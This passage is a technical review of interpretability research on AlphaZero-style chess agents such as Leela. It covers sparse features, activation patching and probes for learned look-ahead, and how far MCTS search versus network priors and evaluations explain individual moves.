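The squared term measures how much the rewriting loses, and the other term, weighted by λ, keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then try to interpret a feature by looking at the positions that activate it most strongly.

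*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combines this technique with Schut and colleagues' comparison of preferred and inferior lines, using Leela. The autoencoder receives the activations for the root position together with those for a later position in one of the lines. Training divides the features into a common group and a distinguishing group. Common features should have the same strengths for both lines and describe their shared starting point, while each distinguishing feature should be active for only one of the lines.

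Poupart tested whether a linear probe could use the distinguishing features to separate preferred lines from inferior ones. The probe's F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.566. A probe on the common features, which were trained to ignore the difference, scored 0.537. Both results are weak, and the small gap suggests that the division between the two sets of features mostly failed. Poupart's text states that the common features did better, which contradicts the results table. Poupart also found features that seem to represent rook threats and the protection of pieces, but describes the examples as cherry-picked.

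Later work has produced clearer features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* replaced every computing module of the Leela network BT4 with a sparse version, including the attention modules that pass information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each unit responded to the same thing. Features from the two kinds of module scored 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's own neurons scored 2.05.

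The researchers also selected some features, wrote a rule for each, and checked the rules with a program. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases that fit the rule in which the feature was active.

| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
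| The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A position the network values above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Features match their rules almost perfectly for simple facts about the board, but much less well for tactical ideas. A low recall may only mean that several narrow features each cover part of one idea. The lower precision for mating threats means that a third of that feature's activations don't fit the description.

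The study also traced how features lead to a move by switching them off and measuring the change in the move's probability. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the raw policy gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers attributed the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role of White's pawn on g2. This explains in readable terms what caused part of one decision, but the evidence comes from a few case studies and concerns only the policy output. In the full program, the search would have corrected the mistake the first time it simulated the mating move, because that move ends the game and returns an exact result.

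Similar tools work on networks outside the AlphaZero family. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, and could link them to the squares involved. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that Litman (2026) used the same method of switching parts off to study one attention head of a small Maia-3, and found that the head suppresses aimless knight moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer. That network struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so finding a concept in it with ordinary positions doesn't guarantee that it can use the concept in unfamiliar ones.

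### Do the readable parts add up to an evaluation?

One method does split an evaluation into parts that add up exactly. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), removes pieces from the board in many combinations, has Stockfish evaluate each altered position as a winning probability for White, and calculates how much each piece contributes on average. The contributions are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings fairly. With only the two kings on the board, the probability is 0.5, so

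evaluation = 0.5 + the sum of the pieces' contributions.

In Spinnato's first example, White has two rooks against a queen, and the evaluation is 0.5. The queen's contribution is the average effect of adding it to the board with no rooks, with one rook and with both. These effects are −0.48, −0.70 and −0.50, which average −0.56. Each rook contributes +0.28. The evaluation without the three pieces is also 0.5, so the total is 0.5 + 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.56 = 0.5.

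The method can reveal surprising facts about a position. In one example, a white pawn helps Black, because White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions that lack it. However, the method doesn't examine how the engine works inside. Each number in the sum combines evaluations that the method can't explain, and Stockfish searched for up to a tenth of a second to produce each evaluation. A reader who knows that a rook is worth +0.28 still can't tell whether the engine values its open file or its attack on the king.

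Probing and sparse-feature studies find meaningful parts inside the network, but nobody has shown that these parts add up to its evaluation. The r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's score measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict another program's evaluation. The fit with six human concepts approximates AlphaZero's value output without using the network's activations.

People can therefore make sense of some of what is inside these networks, which are often described as opaque, but individual evaluations remain opaque. In the eight-simulation example, the network valued the position after move A at +0.10. With good probes, an analyst could find out whether the network represented a threat to the queen in that position, but no published method would show how much of the +0.10 was due to the threat.

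## Does the network look ahead in ways the tree does not show?

The search runs the network once on each new position. If the network works out the next few moves during that single pass, the agent has looked further ahead than its tree goes. Researchers call this learned look-ahead because it comes from training rather than programming. Most of the evidence concerns Leela's policy output in positions where a move is good only because of what follows it.

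### Puzzles that need calculation

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player to move makes the first and third moves of a line and the opponent makes the second. Every line has at least three moves.

They wanted puzzles that are hard to solve by general rules of thumb, so they also ran a very small Leela network with 390,000 parameters and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict. The main network, with 109 million parameters, had to give each of the player's correct moves at least 50%, because if it looks ahead in such a puzzle, it is probably following the known line. About 22,500 puzzles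 remained.

In one of the selected puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the selection. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection.

### Activation patching

Leela's network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. It scores a move from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves at the squares those moves involve. In the example, activations at h4 would carry information about the rook's checkmate while the network is still choosing the knight move.

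They tested this with activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change the position slightly so that the move no longer works, run the network on the changed position, and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with the saved ones.
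4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means that the square held information at that layer which the network needed for its choice.

The change in step 2 has to be subtle. For each puzzle, a program tried several hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut the main network's probability for the correct move below 10% but barely affected the small network. The differences between the two runs are then likely to involve calculation that the small network can't do.

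Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, averaged only 0.55. In the example, the activations at h4 therefore strongly affect the choice of a knight move to g6.

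The important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the square where the two positions differ, in the middle layers it is the landing square of the third move, and in the last layers it is the landing square of the first move. Information about the third move apparently travels to the square where the network uses it to choose the first move.

### An attention head that links the third move to the first

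This network has 24 attention heads in each layer to pass information between squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. The researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 18%, for example. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

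Other heads link squares according to how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the heads for the type of piece making the third move from passing on information from its landing square, leaving the third move itself intact. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

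### Predicting the third move with a probe

Patching shows that a square matters, but not what its activations represent. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to name the third move. It gives every square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁),

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h₁ is the list at the first move's landing square, and U and V are tables of weights that training adjusts. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from.

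After layer 12, the probe was 92% accurate on puzzles it had not been trained on. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network was 15% accurate. A random network still passes on the positions of the pieces, so 15% is roughly what a probe can work out from the board alone, and the other 77 points depend on what the network learned.

The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have a nearly forced line. In an ordinary position, there may be no single third move to predict. All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Some of this mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices and recaptures.

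### Longer lines and two lines at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines, including about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. Probes became less accurate the further ahead the move was. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, accuracy was low but higher than for a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

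How much a later move matters depends on the pattern of moves in the line. Patching its landing square had the strongest effect when the two moves before it landed on the same square, as in a sacrifice and recapture. The effect was weak when the later move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. These patterns were much the same for the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Head L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

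Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. Later moves in both lines therefore influence the network's choice within a single pass.

The newer Leela network BT4 also seems to process candidate moves side by side. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* took the two most probable moves in each position and listed the 100 features that most influenced each move. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. Neither Cruz nor the BT4 researchers identified a step at which the network compares its candidates, as a tree search does.

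Forced checkmates of different lengths are another test of how far one pass can reach. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, ran BT4 without search on 20,000 puzzles for each mate length up to four moves and on 4,465 mates in five. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network's top choice kept the forced mate at every turn.

| Checkmate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
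| Solved by BT4 without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' turns. Finding the right first move doesn't prove that the network represented all nine, because familiar attacking patterns can also suggest that move.

### Reading a policy from each layer

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network solves, while Sandmann and colleagues (2025) studied the same network on puzzles it fails. They adapted the logit lens, a method from language model research, to get move probabilities from the input stage and from each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. To do this, they switched off everything that the later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the policy head.

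The policies get stronger with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament between them, the ratings were:

| Policy read from | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Ratings barely rise between layers 5 and 10, and more than half of the total gain comes after layer 11. This later gain occurs in the same layers where Jenner and colleagues found that information about the third move reaches the first move's landing square.

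The layers also favour different kinds of moves. In a puzzle where Black mates in two by sacrificing a knight on g3, the input stage favours queen moves and the early layers favour captures. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6 with 27%. At layers 9 and 10 it ranks below a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 a rook move ranks first with 52%. The sacrifice ranks first again at layer 13 with 49% and ends at 88%.

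### Correct solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, the correct move is the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They include checkmates in two, which can be solved by looking ahead to the player's next turn. Sandmann and colleagues collected the 8,648 puzzles from the earlier discussion of Leela's raw policy by using Jenner and colleagues' filters but selecting these failures instead of successes. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

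A puzzle could get into this set by luck, because it can count as solved at any of many layers, and a layer that favors checks and captures will find some sacrifices without calculating anything. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 86% of the puzzles they could test. The probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the special weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one mate in two, it cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

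These tests show that information about the winning line is present and affects the output. The evidence that look-ahead produced the middle-layer solutions is weaker. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Setting the special weight to zero displaced the move from first place in 30% of them, and setting all of the head's other weights to zero did so in 10%. The researchers regard the 30% as a lower bound because the information can also travel by other routes.

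In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step. The final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, then ranks another move above it.

### A preference for safe moves

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For a term c and layer ℓ, they calculated

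Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. For example, suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The solution to a forgotten puzzle is usually a sacrifice, so the late layers' preference would count against it.

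The researchers then tested this explanation by steering the network, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations during a pass. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases the preference for a given term, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, while steering in random directions had a much smaller effect. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it.

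This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the steering does more than restore earlier solutions. In the general set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Pushing the network towards risk helps on puzzles because their answers are often sacrifices, checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the threat term merely stands in for these types of move. Terms more closely tied to particular types of move did steer somewhat better, but the threat term worked better than this trend predicted.

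In the general set, steering solved 519 puzzles that the network had originally failed, including 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those no layer had solved. Together with the original failure rate of 11.4%, these figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles in 10,000. Steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

Caution seems to be useful in ordinary play. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%. Its rating without search fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. Puzzle training may have harmed the network in ways other than making it less cautious, but the result shows that solving puzzles more accurately doesn't make a network a better player.

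### How much search recovers the solution

Sandmann and colleagues ran a self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings that had produced the network's training data. These settings count an untried move at the root as a certain win, so the search tries every root move at least once. It stopped after a median of 861 visits and put a mean of 93.1% of them on the correct move. This contradicts one possible explanation, that Leela's policy prefers the safe move because it learns to match the visit counts of a search that prefers it.

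If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have pushed the network towards the solution. The researchers conclude that the failure comes from the network, not its objective. The network probably applies a preference that is right in most training games to rare positions where it is wrong.

They also ran the normal engine, which has no such rule for untried moves, at six search budgets. To measure how much the final layer hurts performance, they built an otherwise identical version that takes its priors from layer 13. The table shows how often each version played the first move of the solution. With a budget of 1, the engine plays its raw policy.

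| Puzzles | Priors from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

On the forgotten puzzles, the normal engine needs 32 simulations to do slightly better than the layer 13 version with eight. The difference almost disappears with a large simulation budget. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer helps only at the smallest budgets.

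The search can recover so many solutions because the network rarely gives them a very low prior. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move has a median prior of 15.9%, high enough for the search to try it early. Once the search has tried it, the value output gives the player a 75.6% chance of winning on average, so the search keeps returning to it. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in BT4, where the correct move ranked second in 71% of the puzzles the network failed.

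### How far the evidence reaches

All of these positions are puzzles, and the look-ahead studies also selected theirs for difficulty. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and nobody has measured how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. In a quiet middlegame position, the network may compute its priors from general patterns alone.

The patching and steering experiments also used a single Leela network, in its original form or after light retraining. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, and the BT4 researchers describe one example of look-ahead. None of these studies examined a Go network, so the results may not apply to KataGo.

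Researchers have identified important squares, a few attention heads and one especially influential weight, but they can't describe step by step how the network gets from a position to a move. They also don't know why the opponent's reply matters so little in patching, even though probes can find it in the activations. Cruz can't say whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, information about later moves affects the output, and the search tree doesn't record it.

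### What this means for the depth of a tree

The depth of a search tree therefore understates how far ahead the agent looked. Suppose a line in the tree ends at the position before the knight sacrifice on g6. The tree contains a high prior for the sacrifice, and information about the rook's checkmate on h4 helped to produce that prior. But the tree does not contain the pawn capture or the checkmate unless the search continues far enough to play them out.

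Adding a fixed number of moves to the tree's depth cannot correct for the network's own look-ahead. The evidence for this look-ahead is good for three moves in sharp tactical positions, weaker for five and slight for seven. A move represented inside the network also differs from a move in the tree, where the program applies the rules, which ensures that the move is legal.

The evidence for leaf evaluations is less direct, because the patching experiments measured only the policy output. The value output uses the same 15 layers, so the same information is available to it. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value output with the average value of the positions one move later, weighted by the policy's probabilities. On the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning, and the average gave 23.0%. A leaf evaluation thus roughly reflects the moves that the policy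 would play next, including its mistakes.

The priors of moves that the search never tries are the hardest to interpret. The network may have calculated that a move loses, given it a low prior from general patterns, or favoured it in a middle layer and then lowered its prior in the last layer. In the mate in two above, the correct move's prior was 5.8%, and the tree would contain that same number in all three cases.

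## How much of a single decision comes from the search?

Every move an AlphaZero-style agent plays depends on the network's priors, on its leaf evaluations and on the search that combines them. How much of the move the search tree explains depends on what counts as an explanation. It could be:

- a record, which contains the computation that produced the move;
- a cause, something without which the agent would have played a different move;
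- a reason, which gives a person good grounds to accept the move.

### The tree as record, cause and reason

The tree is a nearly perfect record of the search if the reader also knows the engine's settings. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela by default flattens the priors with a temperature of 1.359 before the search uses them. This turns priors of 0.90 and 0.10 into about 0.83 and 0.17, so scores calculated from the network's raw output would be wrong.

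The tree records very little of what the network computes. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied represents each position with 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers after each of its 15 layers, but the tree keeps only the evaluation and one prior per legal move.

It is harder to assess how much the tree caused the decision, because many of its numbers could have been different without changing the move. In the eight-simulation example, suppose the first evaluation of move B had been −0.20 instead of +0.20, and the simulations had otherwise returned the same values in the same order. The search would have gone back to A sooner, but B would still have finished with five visits to A's three. To find out which parts of the tree mattered, a reader has to change them and run the search again.

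The search tree contains a good reason for some moves but not for others. In one of the puzzles Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters, AlphaZero moved its queen to a1. The grandmaster was worried about Black's attack with the f-pawn and had not chosen the move. AlphaZero's line answered the attack by moving a knight to e6 and a bishop to h3, which the grandmaster called a very nice idea that is hard to spot. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 in a drawn position where many other moves held the draw. Its line gave the grandmaster no reason to prefer that move.

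Even a convincing line of moves can end with the network's assessment that, say, White is slightly better. A reader who accepts the moves still has to trust that assessment or judge the position independently. The tree fully justifies a move only when its lines reach finished games and cover every reply by the losing side.

### Search as a compromise between values and priors

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit counts approximate. Let q(a) be the search's average value for move a, P(a) its prior, N the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. The shares of visits come close to the list of probabilities π that maximises

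Σ π(a) q(a) − λ Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/π(a)), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N).

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn from π, so it is larger when π puts more weight on moves that scored well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the priors and π, and λ sets the size of the penalty for differing from the priors.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to move a changes the total at the rate q(a) + λP(a)/π(a), so this quantity must be the same number, α, for every move. Solving for π gives

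π(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The PUCT score is the quantity that has to be equal across moves. If we add one visit to each move's count, a move's visit share is (1 + N(s,a))/(|A| + N), and λP(a) divided by this share is c · P(a) · √N/(1 + N(s,a)), the exploration bonus in PUCT. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's bonus. The scores therefore even out, and the visit shares approach the solution.

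Grill and colleagues prove that, if the solution stays fixed during the search, no move's share of the visits differs from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of legal moves and N the number of simulations. After 800 simulations, this bound is about 0.1 percentage points with two legal moves, 3.5 with 30, and 31 with the 362 at the start of a Go game. The formula therefore describes an 800-simulation search well in chess, but may describe one poorly in Go.

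### A two-move example

Suppose a position has two legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.0, and move B has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.1. With c = 1.25, the formula gives these shares:

| Simulations | λ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.123 | 74% | 26% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 99% |

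With two moves, the shares are equal when the value gap is 2λ times the prior gap. Here the prior gap is 0.8 and the value gap is 0.1, so the agent switches from A to B when λ falls below 0.0625, after about 400 simulations. After 800 simulations, 2λ is 0.088. Since the prior gap can't be larger than 1, no priors could then outweigh a value gap of 0.1 if the search has visited both moves.

The influence of the priors fades because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N. In AlphaZero it fades more slowly because c grows during the search. After a million simulations, when c is 5.2, about 5% of the decision would come from the priors and 95% from the search.

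The influence of the leaf evaluations does not decline in this way. As λ approaches zero, only the values q(a) determine the result. If the two moves were equal and the network overrated every position after B by 0.1, a million simulations would still put 99% of the visits on B. A longer search corrects this only if it reaches finished games or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

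The formula also takes q(a) as given, although q(a) depends partly on the priors. The priors determine which replies the search examines at every position below the root. Most of those positions get few visits, and λ is still 0.329 after ten visits, so the priors dominate there even when they have lost most of their influence at the root.

Grill and colleagues tested the theory on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in the training target, the choice of action and the choices inside the tree. With five simulations per action, most of the improvement came from the better training target. With 50 simulations, using the exact solution for training or acting made no noticeable difference, as expected if the visit shares were already close to it. Using it inside the tree still helped, probably because positions deeper in the tree get fewer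 visits.

### Why keep the prior at all?

If the values are what matter in the end, an agent could just play the move with the highest one. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, explain why that would be unwise when the values are estimates. They treat each estimated advantage, meaning how much better a move is than the policy's average, as the truth plus a random error. If the true advantages have a variance of τ² and the error has a variance of σ², the best guess at the true advantage is the estimate multiplied by

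τ² / (τ² + σ²).

In the two-move example, the prior policy's average value is 0.9 × 0.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so B's estimated advantage is 0.09. If the error variance equals the variance of the true advantages, the factor is one half, and B's advantage should count as 0.045. A penalty for moving away from the prior policy then keeps the new policy close to it unless the evidence is strong.

Oren and colleagues built this discount into Gumbel AlphaZero and tested it on chess and 9×9 Go. They also tested it in several other learning methods, and it improved overall performance. Their argument gives some reason to accept a choice that stays near the prior, but they assume that the errors average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a network that misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction.

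### Removing the search at different stages

Search affects an agent at three points. It supplies the targets for training the policy, it picks the moves in the training games, and it picks the moves in actual play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses off separately in MuZero. They used eight tasks:

- 9×9 Go against Pachi, set to a strong amateur level;
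- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets;
- the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, and a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman;
- three simulated control tasks, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run or keeps a humanoid standing.

The table gives scores as a percentage of full MuZero's score, with an untrained agent's score set to 0. None of these three versions searched in actual play.

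| Task | Search for training targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

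A version that looked only one step ahead to form its targets, and otherwise acted on its policy, had a median score of 46.7%. Searching during training therefore accounted for most of the difference between this version and the full agent, and searching during play accounted for the last 10 points. In six of the eight tasks, turning off search during play reduced performance by about 12% or less. The tree from such an agent's search accurately records how it picked an action, but the agent would have done nearly as well without searching during play.

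Go and Acrobot were the exceptions. In Go, the agent beat Pachi in 72% of games with search and 40% without it, a difference of about 230 Elo points. The gap was over 2,000 points for AlphaGo Zero, which played on the full board and used many more simulations than MuZero's 150 here. Part of the benefit of search in Hamrick and colleagues' tasks may come from how their searchless agents picked actions. They sampled in proportion to the priors, which is usually weaker than playing the top choice.

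Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training without changing the number of simulations. A tree two steps deep was enough for reasonable results in every task, even Go and Sokoban, though deeper trees did better in those two. Outside Go, raising the budget to 625 simulations during play lowered trained agents' median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the standard search. More search doesn't always improve the decision, so a larger tree isn't necessarily better evidence for the move.

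Removing the priors from the search hurt performance much more. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn without using the priors and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the exact rules of the environment. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations evaluate each action once, yet the resulting choices were much worse than the raw policy's. In chess, by contrast, both AlphaZero and Leela play better when they choose moves by value than by policy. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value output is least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, because training contains few examples of them. If so, the priors speed up the search and also keep it among positions the network can evaluate.

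These scores are averages over many episodes. They show that an agent could usually do without its search in most of the tasks, but they don't show whether the search changed a particular action.

### Earlier searches inside the prior

During training, the agent repeatedly searches and learns to imitate the results, a cycle usually called expert iteration (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026). Because search has a large effect during training, a decision can depend on search even if the search run for that decision had no influence on it.

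DeepMind's chess agent trained on 44 million games. If games averaged 80 moves, with one search per move and 800 simulations per search, training used about 3.5 billion searches and 2.8 trillion simulations. The prior for a move in a new position is a compressed result of all those simulations.

As Hamrick and colleagues describe MuZero, the program stores the observation, action, reward, visit shares and the search's overall value for each step, but not the search tree itself. In the eight-simulation example, the training target would not include the reply that made A lose its lead, which the network valued at −0.30.

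Keeping the trees would only partly solve the problem. Each training step adjusts weights that the network uses for all positions, so the prior in a new position does not come from any single earlier search. The prior may also differ from what a search there would have produced, as it does on the puzzles where Leela's last layer drops the solution.

Gumbel AlphaZero builds its training targets from the values of the moves rather than from visit shares, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which used the method to measure how hard versions of a puzzle are. For moves the search didn't visit, the method fills in an estimate from the value network. A prior trained this way combines the results of earlier searches with estimates that no search tested.

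### A swap test for one move

A researcher with access to the engine can find out what decided a particular move by replacing parts of the program. This is possible because the search needs only a policy and a value from somewhere. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that AlphaZero's search could in principle run with any policy and value networks trained on the same environment, however their training worked. The test takes five runs from the same position:

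1. Run the network once and note the move with the highest prior.
2. Run the network on the position after each legal move and note the move with the best value.
3. Run the full search and note the move it plays.
4. Repeat the search with priors from another network, keeping the original evaluations.
5. Repeat the search with evaluations from another network, keeping the original priors.

The two-move example shows how the results can depend on the search budget. For the swapped priors, give both moves 0.5. For the swapped evaluations, suppose that another network rates A at 0.1 and B at 0.0. The formula then gives these choices, with the share of visits in brackets:

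| Run | 100 simulations | 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prior | A | A |
| Best value one move ahead | B | B |
| Full search | A (74%) | B (63%) |
| Search with swapped priors | B (68%) | B (83%) |
| Search with swapped evaluations | A (94%) | A (97%) |

For simplicity, the second row uses the same values as the search. At 100 simulations, the priors determine the move, because changing them changes the move and changing the evaluations doesn't. At 800 simulations, the evaluations determine it. The position and the network are the same in both cases, so no fixed percentage of the decision comes from the search.

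In a real position, the possible results point to different explanations:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The search plays the highest-prior move, but not with other priors | The prior decided the move, and the visit counts mostly repeat it |
| The search plays the highest-prior move even with other priors | The evaluations support the move as well |
| The search rejects the highest-prior move, and other evaluations reverse this | The leaf evaluations decided the move, so an explanation has to cover the value output |
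| The best value one move ahead already picks the searched move | The deeper part of the tree may have confirmed the move without being needed to find it |
| The move survives both swaps | The move follows from finished games in the tree, or the networks agree about it |
| The move changes with either swap | The choice was close or depended on several weak preferences |

In the eight-simulation example, the network valued the position after B at +0.20 and the position after A at +0.10, so looking one move ahead would already have favoured B. The other six simulations widened B's lead. In a position with a forced mate, the move should stay the same under both swaps if the search is long enough, because the engine scores checkmates exactly, without the network.

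Sandmann and colleagues' comparison of Leela's last two layers is close to the fourth run, because it changed the priors and kept the evaluations. On the puzzles with dropped solutions, the swap changed many of the moves chosen without search but few of those chosen after 800 simulations. Of these 8,648 puzzles, the normal engine failed 71 at every search budget, and the engine with the swapped priors failed 38.

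Swapping priors would not have helped with some of the remaining failures. The search that produces Leela's training targets missed the solution in 49 of the puzzles. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49, but Leela's value output rated the resulting position as lost in most of them. For these puzzles, swapping the evaluations would be more informative than swapping the priors.

Schut and colleagues compared the choices of two versions of AlphaZero whose networks differed in both their priors and their evaluations, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

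Swapping the network is informative only if the replacement is roughly as good as the original. A much weaker network will change many moves, which shows little about why the original agent chose them. Networks trained on the same games may share mistakes, so a move can stay the same after every swap and still be wrong. Replacing the priors throughout the tree also changes which positions the network evaluates, so isolating their effect at the root requires changing them only there.

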